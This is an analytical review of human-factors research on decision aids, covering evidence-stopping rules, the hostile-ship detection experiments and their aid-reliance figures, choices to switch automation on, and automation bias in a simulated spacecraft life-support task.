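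The cost of evidence can matter even when there are only two possible answers. Suppose an error costs 100, and the only further evidence is a test that costs 5 and settles the matter. A person with no idea of the answer takes the test and is always right. If they have an independent aid that is 96% reliable, trusting it has an expected cost of 4, so skipping the test is the better choice, even though their accuracy falls from 100% to 96%. When evidence comes in small observations at a constant cost, the results are much closer to the guarantee, because the person can gather just as much evidence as they still need.

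### Aids that use the same observations

Many aids, including the one in the hostile-ship task, compute their advice from what the person can already see, so the advice adds no new evidence. If the observations favour A by 4, and an aid that counted the same observations recommends A, A's lead is still 4.

People stop too soon if they count both the evidence and an aid's advice based on that same evidence. Suppose an aid reports at every moment which answer is ahead. When the lead is 4, its advice is right 83.5% of the time, as the independent aid's is. A person who gives it the same head start of 4, as its reliability seems to justify, believes that the lead is 8 and stops. They are then right 83.5% of the time after 13 observations, whereas someone working alone would be right 96.2% of the time after 37. People therefore cannot decide how much weight to give an aid from its reliability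 alone, because they also need to know whether its advice comes from evidence they have already counted.

A shared-evidence aid can still be useful, because people misread, forget and miscount. Suppose a person misreads one observation in ten. Each observation, as they read it, then points to the right answer 58% of the time instead of 60%. To be 96% accurate, they need a lead of 10, which takes an average of 58 observations. An aid that reads and counts without error would reduce that average to 37, but the person benefits only if they let the aid's count replace their own. Displaying the size of the lead helps, because a recommendation alone looks the same whether the lead is 1 or 8.

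Stopping early also makes an aid less reliable if it goes by the majority of the shared observations, but not if it is independent and uses separate data. The aid that uses shared observations is right 60% of the time after one observation, 68% after 5, 73% after 9 and 85% after 25. A person who stops after 5 observations because they heard that this aid is 85% reliable gets advice that is 68% reliable.

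Most real aids probably fall between these extremes. A ship's aid might combine the movements on the operator's screen with a signal from another sensor. Only the sensor's contribution should then count as a head start, but the operator cannot separate it unless the aid shows where its recommendation came from.

### How people stop without an aid

In *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making*, Busemeyer and Rapoport (1988) compared when people stopped gathering evidence with when the best rule would have them stop. Nine students, all with some training in statistics, played doctors who had to tell two equally common diseases apart. They could buy as many tests as they liked, and each test had a 0.65 probability of pointing to the right disease. Each participant in an experiment diagnosed 1,125 patients. In the first experiment, a wrong diagnosis cost 25 cents. Each test cost a quarter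 of a cent in one condition, while the price kept falling in another and kept rising in a third.

At the constant price, the best rule is to stop at a lead of 4, which gives 92% accuracy after about 11 tests. The six participants averaged 87% accuracy after about 9 tests. They stopped early and also inefficiently, because a fixed lead of 3 would have given almost the same accuracy after about 7 tests. But the loss was small, since tests and errors together cost them about 5.5 cents per patient, compared with 4.8 cents under the best rule.

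The inefficiency arose because people accepted weaker evidence as a decision went on. At the constant price, they stopped in about 2% of cases when the first two tests agreed. When the third test then disagreed and the fourth agreed again, the lead was still two tests, but they stopped in 20% of cases. Under the best rule, a lead that is too small to justify stopping after two tests is still too small after four.

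Poor memory does not explain this. In the second experiment, the screen always showed the count of positive and negative results, and people still lowered their standards. Busemeyer and Rapoport also describe a 1969 experiment in which Pitz and colleagues gave one group physical counters and made another keep the tally in their heads. After long inconclusive sequences, the two groups were equally willing to stop with no lead. When people stopped with a lead, their diagnosis agreed with the total evidence more than 99% of the time.

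These results suggest that an aid that only keeps count would add little in such a simple task, because people already knew which answer was ahead but had difficulty deciding how far ahead it should be before they stopped gathering evidence. Such an aid could help much more in the ship task, where the operator has to remember how six ships responded to a series of moves.

Busemeyer and Rapoport tested seven models and preferred a short-sighted rule, under which people stop once the expected loss from a mistake is no greater than the price of the next test. To fit the data, they had to add a term for impatience to the price. For one participant, they estimated this term at about a quarter of a cent times the test number. The fifth test then effectively cost 1.5 cents and the twentieth 5.25, which lowers the required lead from about 4.4 to 2.1. The model reproduced the general pattern but underestimated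 how often people stopped after some mixed sequences. In the four-test example above, it predicted a stopping rate of 9%, but the actual rate was 20%.

Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, found steadier thresholds. Participants watched a pigeon wander across the screen towards one of two piles of seeds, taking five steps a second. They pressed a key when they were ready to say which pile it would reach. The pigeon's position was the running total of the evidence, so its position when a person decided directly showed that person's threshold. Three groups of 60 people did versions of the task. Each block allowed 600 steps in total, so a slow decision left fewer steps for later ones.

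Within a block, people's thresholds were roughly constant and declined only slightly in longer decisions. It is unclear why the decline was so much weaker than in the diagnosis task. A visible total can't fully explain the difference, because the second diagnosis experiment had one too. Perhaps people grow impatient sooner when they have to request and pay for every observation than when observations arrive automatically.

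People also adjusted their thresholds sensibly when conditions changed in ways they could foresee. They waited for more evidence when errors began to cost four coins. They let the pigeon go further when its steps were noisier throughout a block. If the quality of the steps changed at an announced moment during a decision, they tended to move their thresholds in the direction that would earn more. But when the quality of the evidence varied randomly between good and poor from one decision to the next, they used about the same threshold for both.

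Kalburge and colleagues describe the results as "good enough" rather than optimal, because people settled for thresholds that earned nearly the maximum. The bonus may have encouraged this. Participants received it for any block in which they earned at least 80% of what an ideal player would, so they had little reason to aim higher.

A constant threshold describes people less well when the quality of the evidence changes without warning during a decision. In *Confidence control for efficient behaviour in dynamic environments*, Balsdon and Philiastides (2024) had 20 people judge the direction of moving dots that could become clearer or less clear within the first second. People answered quickly and accurately when the early evidence was good, and held off answering when it was poor. A model with one fixed threshold could not reproduce both patterns. A model in which growing confidence speeds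 up commitment to an answer fitted much better. An operator's moves also vary in how much they reveal, so the ship task may be closer to this experiment than to the pigeon task.

None of these people had an aid, but how they decide when to stop affects how much an aid could help them. If a person's threshold falls with time, an independent aid should make them more accurate as well as faster, because they will more often reach the threshold while it is still high. The worked example leaves out this gain in accuracy because its threshold is constant. The pigeon results also suggest that people could learn to stop at the right point if the aid's reliability is stable and known. They would probably find this harder if its reliability changed unpredictably from case to case, unless the aid showed them each time how strong its evidence was.

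## The hostile-ship experiment: higher accuracy with fewer observations

The best stopping rule is easiest to calculate when there are two possible answers and every observation is equally informative. The hostile-ship task instead has six suspects, and how much a player learns from a move depends on its direction. Few researchers have studied decision aids under such conditions. When Patton and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment, they knew of only one earlier study, by Kleinmuntz and Thomas in 1987, of automated help for people who gather evidence through a series of their own actions.

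### The task

The player's ship is a yellow cross near the middle of the screen, and six numbered circles are the other ships. Each click on an arrow key moves the cross one step left, right, up or down, and all the other ships move one step at the same time. Players can click at most once a second but can wait as long as they like between clicks.

One of the six ships is hostile, and it either hunts or shadows the player. A hunting ship steps in the direction that brings it closest to the player. A shadowing ship copies the player's steps, so its distance from the player stays about the same. The other five ships ignore the player. Three head for invisible fixed points, and two patrol in rectangles around the centre of the screen. On about one step in four, each ship moves in a random direction instead of following its pattern.

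The player must make at least 5 moves and can make up to 35. After ending the trial, the player names the hostile ship and says whether it was hunting or shadowing. A blind guess at both has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The program then shows whether the answer was correct, but not which ship was hostile.

Some moves are much more useful than others. Suppose the player keeps moving right while a harmless ship is also patrolling to the right. The harmless ship matches the player's steps as often as a shadowing ship would, so these moves don't help the player tell the two apart. If the player then turns upwards, a shadowing ship also goes up at least 75% of the time, while the patrolling ship goes up less than 25% of the time, unless it has just reached a corner of its route. The turn is therefore more informative than all the moves before it. The first study of the task, *Detection of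 Hostile Intent by Spatial Movements* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2021), found that people did better when they varied their direction but also made some runs of moves in the same direction. The runs may have helped because several identical steps are easier to remember than a zigzag.

### How well people do alone

Random ship movements explain only part of this task's difficulty. In the 2021 study, 0%, 25% or 50% of the ships' movements were random. Accuracy fell as the randomness increased, but even when no movements were random, people identified the hostile ship only about 60% of the time.

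Memory seems to explain some of the rest. In *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), 33 people did the task with and without "history trails", lines that show each ship's last nine positions. Accuracy was 66% with the trails and 57% without them. People made almost the same number of moves (15.5 with trails and 15.8 without), so the trails helped them learn more from each move.

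A second experiment in the same paper varied the number of ships. Accuracy was 58% with three ships and 47% with six. The trails helped about as much with six ships as with three, although they should have helped more with six if they worked only by relieving memory. Patton and colleagues suggest that the trails mainly help people tell hunting from shadowing, while extra ships mainly make the suspect harder to find. But people who picked the right ship also named the right behaviour 92% of the time in the first experiment and 86% in the second. This left little room for improvement at that stage, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

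Distance also affects how easy a ship is to identify, but mostly for hunting ships. A distant hunter needs only slight changes of heading to follow the player, so it looks much like a ship on a straight course. A shadowing ship's steps look the same wherever the ship is on the screen.

*The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 people with three, six and nine ships. Participants averaged 15.3, 17.5 and 19.8 moves respectively, and their overall accuracy was 53%. After a correction for guessing, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A steady threshold would produce roughly this pattern, because a person with more suspects to rule out needs more observations to become equally sure. The fit is not exact, because uncorrected accuracy was somewhat higher with fewer ships.

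Patton and colleagues conclude that people in all three conditions gathered far too little evidence, given that 35 moves were available. For accuracy, they are probably right. In simulations for the 2023 experiment, an algorithm that simply counted suspicious steps approached its maximum accuracy of 94% after about 24 moves. But people who stopped after 17 or 18 moves were right half the time, so they must also have missed much of the evidence in those moves.

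Whether they were wrong to stop so early depends on the value of their time. At the 2022 experiments' pace of two seconds a move, using all 35 moves instead of 17.5 would have added about 35 seconds to each trial, or 21 minutes over the 36 trials. The published methods mention no bonus for correct answers, so participants recruited online had little reason to spend the extra time.

### What the aid did

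The 2023 experiment added an aid that does this counting. After each move, it adds up how often each ship has stepped as a hunter would, and how often as a shadower would. From the sixth move on, it turns the ship with the highest count yellow, breaking ties at random. The highlighted ship can therefore change during a trial. The instructions told participants that the aid became more accurate with more moves, and one of the three practice trials included it.

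Patton and colleagues recruited 128 people online and excluded two who made very few moves and scored below chance. The other 126 did 8 trials without the aid, 16 with it, and 2 more without it, always in that order. The session took about 45 minutes.

| | First 8 trials, unaided | Next 16 trials, aided | Last 2 trials, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 50% | 75% | about 45% |
| Average moves | about 20 | 15.9 | about 17 |

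The gain over the person was therefore about 25 percentage points. The aid highlighted the hostile ship in 87% of trials, so the gain over the aid, taken at face value, was −12 points.

With the aid, people made about four fewer moves but were more accurate, so reduced caution alone does not explain the change. The aid had no extra evidence, but it stored and read each step correctly.

The 87% reliability figure is unusual because this aid cannot work alone. Someone has to steer the ship and decide when to stop, and both choices affect how good the advice is. For example, a player who moves alongside a patrolling ship may cause the aid to highlight it. So even a participant who copied every highlight contributed to the result. If an organisation replaced the operator, it would need an automatic steering rule as well as the aid. Patton and colleagues simulated three simple rules (a straight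 line, a circle and random moves), and with these the aid approached 94% after about 24 moves. The participants fell short of that figure by more than 12 points, although the automatic system would need about eight more moves per trial.

### Where the 12 points went

Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, although it looks like the result of people rejecting good advice. Patton and colleagues describe their accuracy measure in two ways. In the text, a correct answer names both the right ship and the right behaviour, but the caption of the accuracy graph mentions only the ship. The compliance figures show which description is right.

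Participants' final answers agreed with the highlight in 87% of all aided trials, and in 71% of the trials where the highlight was wrong. In every 100 aided trials, the highlight was wrong in 13, and participants agreed with about 9 of these. The other 78 or so agreements were with correct highlights, so participants agreed with about 89% of the 87 correct highlights.

In the formula for aided accuracy, r is then 0.87, a is 0.89 and b is 0.29. People found the right ship by agreeing with a correct highlight in 78% of trials. Rejecting wrong highlights could add at most 4 points, if people always found the right ship afterwards, so they must have named the right ship in 78–82% of trials. The reported 75% is below this range, so it cannot be the accuracy for the ship alone. It fits the stricter definition, which requires both the right ship and the right behaviour. When people picked the right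 ship, they named the right behaviour 93% of the time, and 93% of 78–82% is 72–76%.

The participants' 75% accuracy on both questions implies about 81% accuracy on the ship. The steps below show roughly how accuracy fell from the aid's 87% to the participants' 75%.

| | Trials per 100 |
|---|---|
| Highlight on the hostile ship | 87 |
| Right highlights that people rejected | −9 |
| Wrong highlights that people replaced with the right ship | +3 |
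| People named the right ship | 81 |
| Right ship, but wrong behaviour | −6 |
| People named both correctly | 75 |

About half the gap therefore comes from rejected advice, and the other half from the question about behaviour, which the highlight did not cover. A participant who accepted every highlight and named the behaviour as well as these participants did would have scored about 81% on the strict measure. A fair estimate is that people scored about 6 points below the aid, whether the comparison uses the ship alone (81% against 87%) or both answers (75% against 81%). This is a much smaller shortfall than the published comparison suggests.

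These figures are approximate, especially the number of errors that people corrected, which could be between two and four because the published percentages are rounded. The 93% seems to cover all the trials, so the calculation also assumes that people named the behaviour equally well with and without the aid.

People accepted 71% of wrong highlights and rejected only 11% of right ones, which fits the description in *Research Projects*, a web page about this line of work, of a tendency to over-rely on the aid. But because the aid was usually right, every 100 trials included about 9 cases of misuse (accepting a wrong highlight) and 9 of disuse (rejecting a right one). Accepting every highlight would have led people to the right ship in 87 of those trials instead of 81. To beat the aid, they would have had to be at least 6.7 times as likely to reject a wrong highlight as a right one, but they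 were only 2.7 times as likely.

### Did people follow the highlight blindly?

Patton and colleagues argue that participants did not always accept the aid's highlights, because they agreed with 71% of the wrong ones, significantly lower than the aid's 87% reliability. This rules out some simple strategies. Someone who accepted every highlight would agree with all the wrong ones, and someone who accepted a random 87% of highlights would agree with 87% of the wrong ones.

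But it does not rule out blind copying on most trials. Half of participants' unaided answers were right on both questions, which implies that they found the right ship about 54% of the time. If they copied the highlight without thinking in 77% of trials and ignored it in the rest, they would agree with 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.54 = 89% of right highlights, as they actually did. They would also agree with about 79% of wrong highlights if their own mistakes fell evenly on the five other ships. They actually agreed with 71% of wrong highlights, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 77%.

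People seem to have rejected wrong highlights slightly more often than this mixture predicts, but the difference is small. If practice had raised their own accuracy on the ship to 60%, the prediction would fall to 76%, which is inside the interval. The interval is also probably too narrow. The published test implies about 245 trials with a wrong highlight, or two per person, and seems to treat them all as independent, although some people were surely more trusting than others.

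There is some reason to think people did check the highlighted ships. The aid errs when a harmless ship moves suspiciously, and people who ignored the aid might well suspect the same ship. That would raise the expected agreement with wrong highlights above 79%, making the actual 71% harder to explain by copying. But people could also have been selective without studying the ships. If two ships have similar counts, the highlight may keep jumping between them, and anyone can see from this that the advice is unreliable.

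The averages also don't show how participants differed. If half the participants always copied the aid and the other half accepted 42% of its wrong highlights, the average would still be 71%. Each participant saw only about two wrong highlights, too few to tell these two groups apart.

Copying would also explain why the highlight helped much more than the earlier set-size experiments would suggest. Patton and colleagues noted this difference and inferred that the automation had changed how people did the task. In the set-size experiments, people still had to identify which of the remaining ships was hostile. With the highlight, they could accept the aid's answer, and doing so every time would have raised their accuracy from 50% to about 81%.

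### Practice, fatigue and the last two trials

Every participant did the unaided trials first, so accuracy might have risen in the aided block just because people had practised. Patton and colleagues argue that practice should have made accuracy higher in the last two trials than in the first eight, but it was significantly lower. They add that fatigue does not obviously explain this decline, because accuracy stayed level or rose slightly within each block.

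The argument works well for accuracy. Practice can't easily explain a 25-point rise that disappears as soon as the aid is removed. Moderate practice or fatigue would change the size of the benefit but could not produce it. For example, if unaided accuracy fell steadily from 50% at the start to 45% at the end, it would be about 47% in the middle of the aided block, and the aid's benefit would be 28 points instead of 25.

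The argument is much weaker for the number of moves. After the aid was removed, people made about 17 moves, only one more than with the aid and still fewer than the original 20. If they were gradually speeding up throughout the session, they would have been making about 18 moves by the middle of the aided block even without help, and the aid would have saved two or three moves instead of four. Alternatively, the aid may have saved all four, and people kept the habit of stopping early after it was gone. Telling these explanations apart would have required half the participants to start with the aid, but the order was fixed.

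The drop below the starting level is also hard to interpret. Patton and colleagues had hoped that the aid would free people's attention to learn what hostile movement looks like. They conclude that the task was too demanding for this, and compare the drop to an "automation gone" effect in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015). That paper examined the first failure of an aid that had worked correctly many times, and in one kind of failure the advice was missing. In the ship experiment, participants were not caught off guard in the same way, because the instructions warned them that the aid would be gone for the last two trials.

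Loss of skill is one possible reason for the drop. Another is that people had become used to stopping after about 16 moves, which was often enough with a highlight but too few without one. They may also have put in less effort because they knew the session was nearly over. Accuracy was steady within the earlier blocks, but effort could still have fallen once the aid disappeared. The reason matters in practice because an operator who has lost the skill needs retraining, while one who stops too soon may only need a reminder to keep looking. Two trials per person are too few to separate these explanations, since each person's score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

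### Explaining the highlight

Half the participants also saw a sentence below the map that gave the reason for the highlight, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed the player on 13 of the last 15 moves. Patton and colleagues expected this to help people judge when to trust the aid.

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 5.49 | 5.03 |
| Agreement with the highlight | 88% | 86% |
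| Agreement when the highlight was wrong | 74% | 68% |
| Average moves with the aid | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| Accuracy after the aid was gone | 50% | 39% |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. Accuracy with the aid did not differ significantly either.

The sentence contained useful information. Suppose a hostile ship fits the hostile pattern on three moves out of four and a harmless ship fits it on one out of four. Each move that fits then triples the odds that the ship is hostile, and each move that doesn't fit divides them by three. A hostile ship is therefore 3¹¹, or about 177,000, times as likely as a harmless one to fit on 13 of 15 moves, but only 3 times as likely to fit on 8 of 15. In the actual task, harmless ships can match far more often if the player steers alongside them, so 177,000 is too high. People could have accepted the highlight when the count was lopsided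 and kept moving when it was close.

The explanations do not seem to have helped. With them, people accepted slightly more of the wrong highlights, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The participants who sorted coloured dots also gained nothing from a number that showed the strength of the aid's evidence.

People did notice the sentence. When it first appeared, they took 2.3 seconds to make their next move, up from 1.7 seconds for the previous one. People without explanations showed no such delay. Patton and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped reading the text because it was away from the ships, or had no attention to spare for it while tracking six ships. They also note that people who had found the right ship could already name its behaviour 93% of the time, so being told the behaviour added little. This last point doesn't explain why people ignored the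 count, which could have helped them choose a ship.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each group had about 120 trials with a wrong highlight, so the 6-point difference in agreement is about as large as its standard error. The 11-point difference after the aid was removed is the most interesting of these results because, if real, it would mean that explanations helped people learn the task. But it is based on two trials per person, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine if explanations had no effect.

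### A second aid for the same task

In one experiment for the doctoral dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) tested a different aid with 50 people and 5 to 20 ships. Its machine-learning models assessed 26 features of the ships' movements. The aid outlined a ship in yellow if the models were at least 50% confident that it was hostile, and in red if they were at least 75% confident. It could therefore mark several ships at once, or none.

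Accuracy at identifying both the hostile ship and its behaviour rose from 26% without the aid to 43% with it, a gain of 17 percentage points. The hostile ship was among those the aid had marked at the end of the trial 74% of the time, so people using the aid appeared to do 31 points worse than the aid alone. This comparison is even less like-for-like than the one in the first experiment, because if the aid marks three ships and one is hostile, the aid counts as correct, but the person still has to choose between the three and name the behaviour.

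Thirteen of the 50 people did worse with this aid than without it. Some of this is noise, because each person did only 16 trials of each kind. Even if the aid had helped everyone equally, chance would have made about six people appear to do worse. The excess over six suggests that the aid helped some people much less than others, and it may have harmed a few. Everyone again did the unaided trials first, so practice could have contributed to the average gain, and this time there were no later unaided trials to test for it.

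### Would more moves have made people more accurate?

In all these studies, people who made more moves tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.40 in a comparable condition of the 2021 study, 0.21 and 0.12 in the two 2022 experiments, and 0.57 in the 2024 study. In the 2023 experiment it was 0.47 overall, 0.37 with the aid and 0.33 without it. Patton and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and suggest in the 2024 paper that people might have done better by making more moves.

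More moves surely help someone who is paying attention, because they provide more evidence and, with the aid, better advice. But the correlation is across different people, and those who made more moves may also have watched the ships more closely. A few careless participants could produce much of the correlation. Suppose 90% of people average 18 moves and 65% accuracy, with no link between the two within that group, while the other 10% rush, averaging 8 moves and 25% accuracy. If moves typically vary by 5 and accuracy by 15 points within each group, the correlation across everyone is about 0.3. In that case, making the careful majority take more moves would not improve their accuracy. The 2023 exclusions removed only two people, both extreme cases.

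Comparing conditions gives a different result from comparing people. People made more moves when there were more ships, but were no more accurate. With the aid, they made fewer moves and were much more accurate. People make more moves both when a case is harder and when they are more careful, but difficulty lowers accuracy while care raises it. Even comparing one person's long and short trials would not reveal the benefit of extra evidence, because someone who always stops at the same level of certainty is equally accurate on both. They would be more accurate on all trials if they waited until they were more certain before stopping.

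In a later study, *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) first required participants to make many moves. They also required participants to use an aid during that phase, so the effect of the moves alone remains unclear. A cleaner test would randomly end trials after 12 or 24 moves, both with and without the aid. It would show how much accuracy each extra move adds and how much people lose when they stop four moves sooner because of a highlight.

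## How much people check, and when they choose to use the aid

Participants in the 2023 ship experiment chose when to stop moving, but they could not choose whether to have the highlight. Many real aids can be switched off, so their users decide both whether to use the aid and how much evidence to gather before accepting its advice. These decisions affect each other, because people who leave the aid off need more evidence of their own, and gathering more evidence gives them more chance to find out how good the aid is.

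### Requiring people to gather more evidence

*The Choice to Use Automation*, a 2025 paper by Patton, Clegg and colleagues, covers both how much people check and when they choose to use the aid. Clegg reports on his laboratory's *Research* web page that people often did not turn the aid on when they had the choice. Requiring them to gather more evidence while the aid was running seemed to make them use it more.

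This could happen for at least two reasons. The aid in the 2023 experiment became more reliable as moves accumulated, and if the same was true here, people who had to keep moving saw the aid when it was most reliable. Longer trials are also more tiring, which makes people more willing to accept help. If people learned how reliable the aid can be, they should keep using it after the requirement ends, but if they were only tired, the effect should disappear once they can stop early again.

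The later study by Patton and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Participants first had to make many moves with an aid. Once they could choose how much evidence to gather and when to use the aid, they gathered less and used it less often than they had been required to, but they still did better than in unaided trials. Patton and colleagues conclude that briefly practising good habits can improve people's later decisions.

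The comparison with unaided trials only weakly supports that conclusion, because people who sometimes use a helpful aid will do better than people with no aid, whether or not they were trained. A group with the same free choice but no compulsory phase would show how much the training added. The drop in use is also less discouraging than it sounds, because the requirement had already raised use so much that free choice could hardly raise it further.

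### Confidence in oneself and trust in the aid

Studies from the 1990s by Lee and Moray and by Riley suggested that people turn automation on when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job. Patton tested this idea in the three experiments of the 2023 dissertation.

In the first, 150 students ran a simulated warehouse. They had three seconds to dispatch each truck once it was full, while also matching package codes on the other half of the screen. An 86% reliable aid could flash the word "DISPATCH" over the truck. After working with and without it, the students chose whether to have it for another block, once with easy codes and once with hard ones. Hard codes cut the share of trucks dispatched on time from 63% to 57%, but the students' confidence in their own dispatching barely changed. Their choices barely changed either, as 55% turned the aid on at one level of difficulty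 and 60% at the other.

Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did and were more confident in themselves. It is unclear whether these attitudes led to the choice or resulted from it, because Patton asked about them only after the block in which students chose whether to use the aid, to avoid influencing that choice. By then, students who chose the aid had used it for another block, and those who refused it had practiced more by hand.

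Students who worked by hand first and then with the aid were more likely to choose the aid than those who did the reverse. Patton suggests that starting by hand makes the aid's benefit more noticeable. Another possible explanation is inertia, since these students were already using the aid when they had to choose.

In the second experiment, which had 5 to 20 ships, the aid had raised average accuracy by 17 points. In the last eight trials the aid was off unless participants turned it on, which they did 67% of the time. If the aid still gave the same benefit, leaving it off in a third of trials would lower overall accuracy by nearly 6 points. Accuracy in these trials was 47% with the aid on and 19% with it off. That 28-point gap probably exaggerates the aid's effect, because people who turn it on may also be trying harder.

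People who did badly alone were no more likely to use the aid (the correlation between unaided accuracy and use was 0.007), and those who had gained more from it were only slightly more likely to use it (a correlation of 0.20). Patton finds this surprising, but even someone who kept a perfect tally of their scores could not have been sure that the aid was helping. With 16 trials of each kind, the typical chance error in the difference between a person's aided and unaided scores is about as large as the average benefit.

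The third experiment, with 86 people, was meant to change how hard the task felt without changing how hard it was. Everyone did trials with 15 ships, after trials with either 2 or 28. The manipulation failed, since both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult, but the experiment showed how use of the aid varied with the number of ships.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
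| Accuracy, with and without the aid together | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust in the aid minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Free-choice trials with the aid on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

All four rows change a lot between 2 and 15 ships and little after that, so we cannot tell from the averages which of them drives use of the aid. Patton therefore used a regression to separate the influences. More ships and lower self-confidence each predicted more use, while perceived workload, perceived difficulty and trust did not. Going from 2 ships to 28 multiplies the odds of using the aid by an estimated factor of nearly five, and each extra point of self-confidence cuts them by an estimated third or so. The dissertation's abstract states that perceived workload influenced use, but this regression does not support that.

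Trust seems to matter less than the attention it gets from researchers would suggest. Patton's review of earlier studies found an average correlation of only 0.13 between people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. In the third experiment, the difference between trust and self-confidence predicted dependence better, with a correlation of 0.32, but still left about 90% of the variation unexplained. Self-confidence would be a good guide to when to use the aid if people knew how accurate they were, but they had only a rough idea, as its correlation with their unaided accuracy was 0.34.

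### Advice that people have to ask for

An aid can also give advice only on the cases where the user requests it. Liang and colleagues tried this in the first of their two experiments on judging the direction of moving dots. Working alone, people were right on about 95% of easy trials and about 55% of hard ones. The aid was right 70% of the time for some participants and 80% for others.

Someone who copied the better aid on hard trials would gain 25 points, but there is almost nothing to gain from the aid on easy trials. If the person's errors and the aid's are unrelated, an 80% reliable aid disagrees with a 95% accurate person in 23 of every 100 trials, and the person is right in 19 of those. Yet participants asked for advice on easy trials more often when the aid was 80% reliable than when it was 70% reliable. Perhaps they wanted reassurance, or could not tell that an easy trial was easy.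 They spent time on advice that they should nearly always have ignored when it contradicted them.

In the second experiment, the recommendation appeared automatically after either 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter wait, people more often looked at the advice and then disagreed with it. This may be partly because different trials lasted long enough for the advice to appear, so it isn't clear evidence that people value advice less when they wait less for it. People still undecided after 2.8 seconds are probably struggling and glad of an answer, while more of those still watching at 1.8 seconds will already have a fair idea and so more reason to disagree.

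This selection affects any comparison between advice that people request and advice they are shown without asking. People tend to request advice when they are unsure, so they will agree with requested advice more often even if they weigh both kinds in the same way. To separate the effect of being unsure from any difference in how people weigh the advice, an experimenter could let people request advice and also show it on a random half of the occasions when they don't.

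Giving people more control over automation does not necessarily help them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it revealed more about its workings, but letting them choose how much it revealed was no better than a fixed setting. In studies that Patton reviews, people who could choose among several levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In one of these studies, from 1995, people with seven hours of training switched more often than beginners, which suggests that choosing takes effort.

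### What people inspect before accepting a diagnosis

Once the aid is on, the user still has to decide how much to check it. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured this directly in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something goes wrong, such as a leaking oxygen valve, an alarm comes on and the aid suggests a diagnosis. The operator can accept it and order the repair at once, or check it first. Tank levels, gas flows and graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and then remain visible for ten seconds, so the computer records every item the operator inspects.

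In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 56 engineering students a day of training on this system. Fourteen worked without an aid throughout, and the other 42 had an aid for three 40-minute blocks. For some, the aid only named the fault. For others, it also listed what to do, and for the rest, it carried out the actions once they had confirmed the diagnosis. Those with an aid were told that it could be wrong and that they should check it. It diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly.

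While the aid was right, students who had it chose the correct repair almost every time, compared with 91% for those without it. The aid was wrong on one fault, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed that fault. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis went on to find the real fault, the aided students were about 98% accurate over all 19 faults, which is 7 points above the unaided students and 3 points above the aid alone.

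Manzey and colleagues separately counted checks of readings that were necessary to confirm the diagnosis and checks of readings that were relevant but not essential. Over the three blocks, people checked fewer and fewer of the nonessential readings but kept checking about 94% of the necessary ones. They were learning which checks they could skip, although a count of clicks alone would have made them look increasingly careless.

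The students skimped on the most laborious checks. They completed 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, which required two readings, but only 91% for the most complex ones, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the repair itself tended to leave out these interventions. This group also identified faults faster, in about 21 seconds against 28 for the other two aided groups, although all three received the same diagnoses.

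An incomplete check can be worse than no check because the effort may be wasted. If three readings are consistent with two different faults and only the fourth distinguishes them, someone who stops after three has done most of the work and learned nothing about whether the aid is right.

### Looking without noticing

Incomplete checking explains only some of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. The numbers differ between experiments, but in each one some people looked at the evidence against the aid and still agreed with it.

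| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened all the necessary readings |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* | 17 of 23 | about a fifth |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 |

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who caught the aid's mistake and students who missed it had spent equally long on each reading before the aid failed. When it failed, those who caught the mistake slowed down, while the others kept their usual pace. The students may have slowed down because they noticed the mistake, since people naturally stop to think when a reading contradicts the aid. The result therefore doesn't show that reading more slowly would have helped the others catch it.

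To get better evidence, the second experiment stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and used a questionnaire to find out what they had inspected and seen. Of the five who had opened every necessary reading and still followed the aid, four could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one of the five knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Among the 77 who caught the mistake, only four had similar gaps in memory.

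Manzey and colleagues conclude that these people opened the readings without paying attention to them. They may instead have paid attention, but misread or misremembered the flow as normal because of the diagnosis. Four people are too few to decide between these explanations. Either way, a record of which readings a person opened overstates how much they checked.

### What people learn from a failure

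In the second experiment, half of the 88 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start. When it failed at the end of the session, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The number of correct diagnoses in between, either 5 or 20, made no clear difference.

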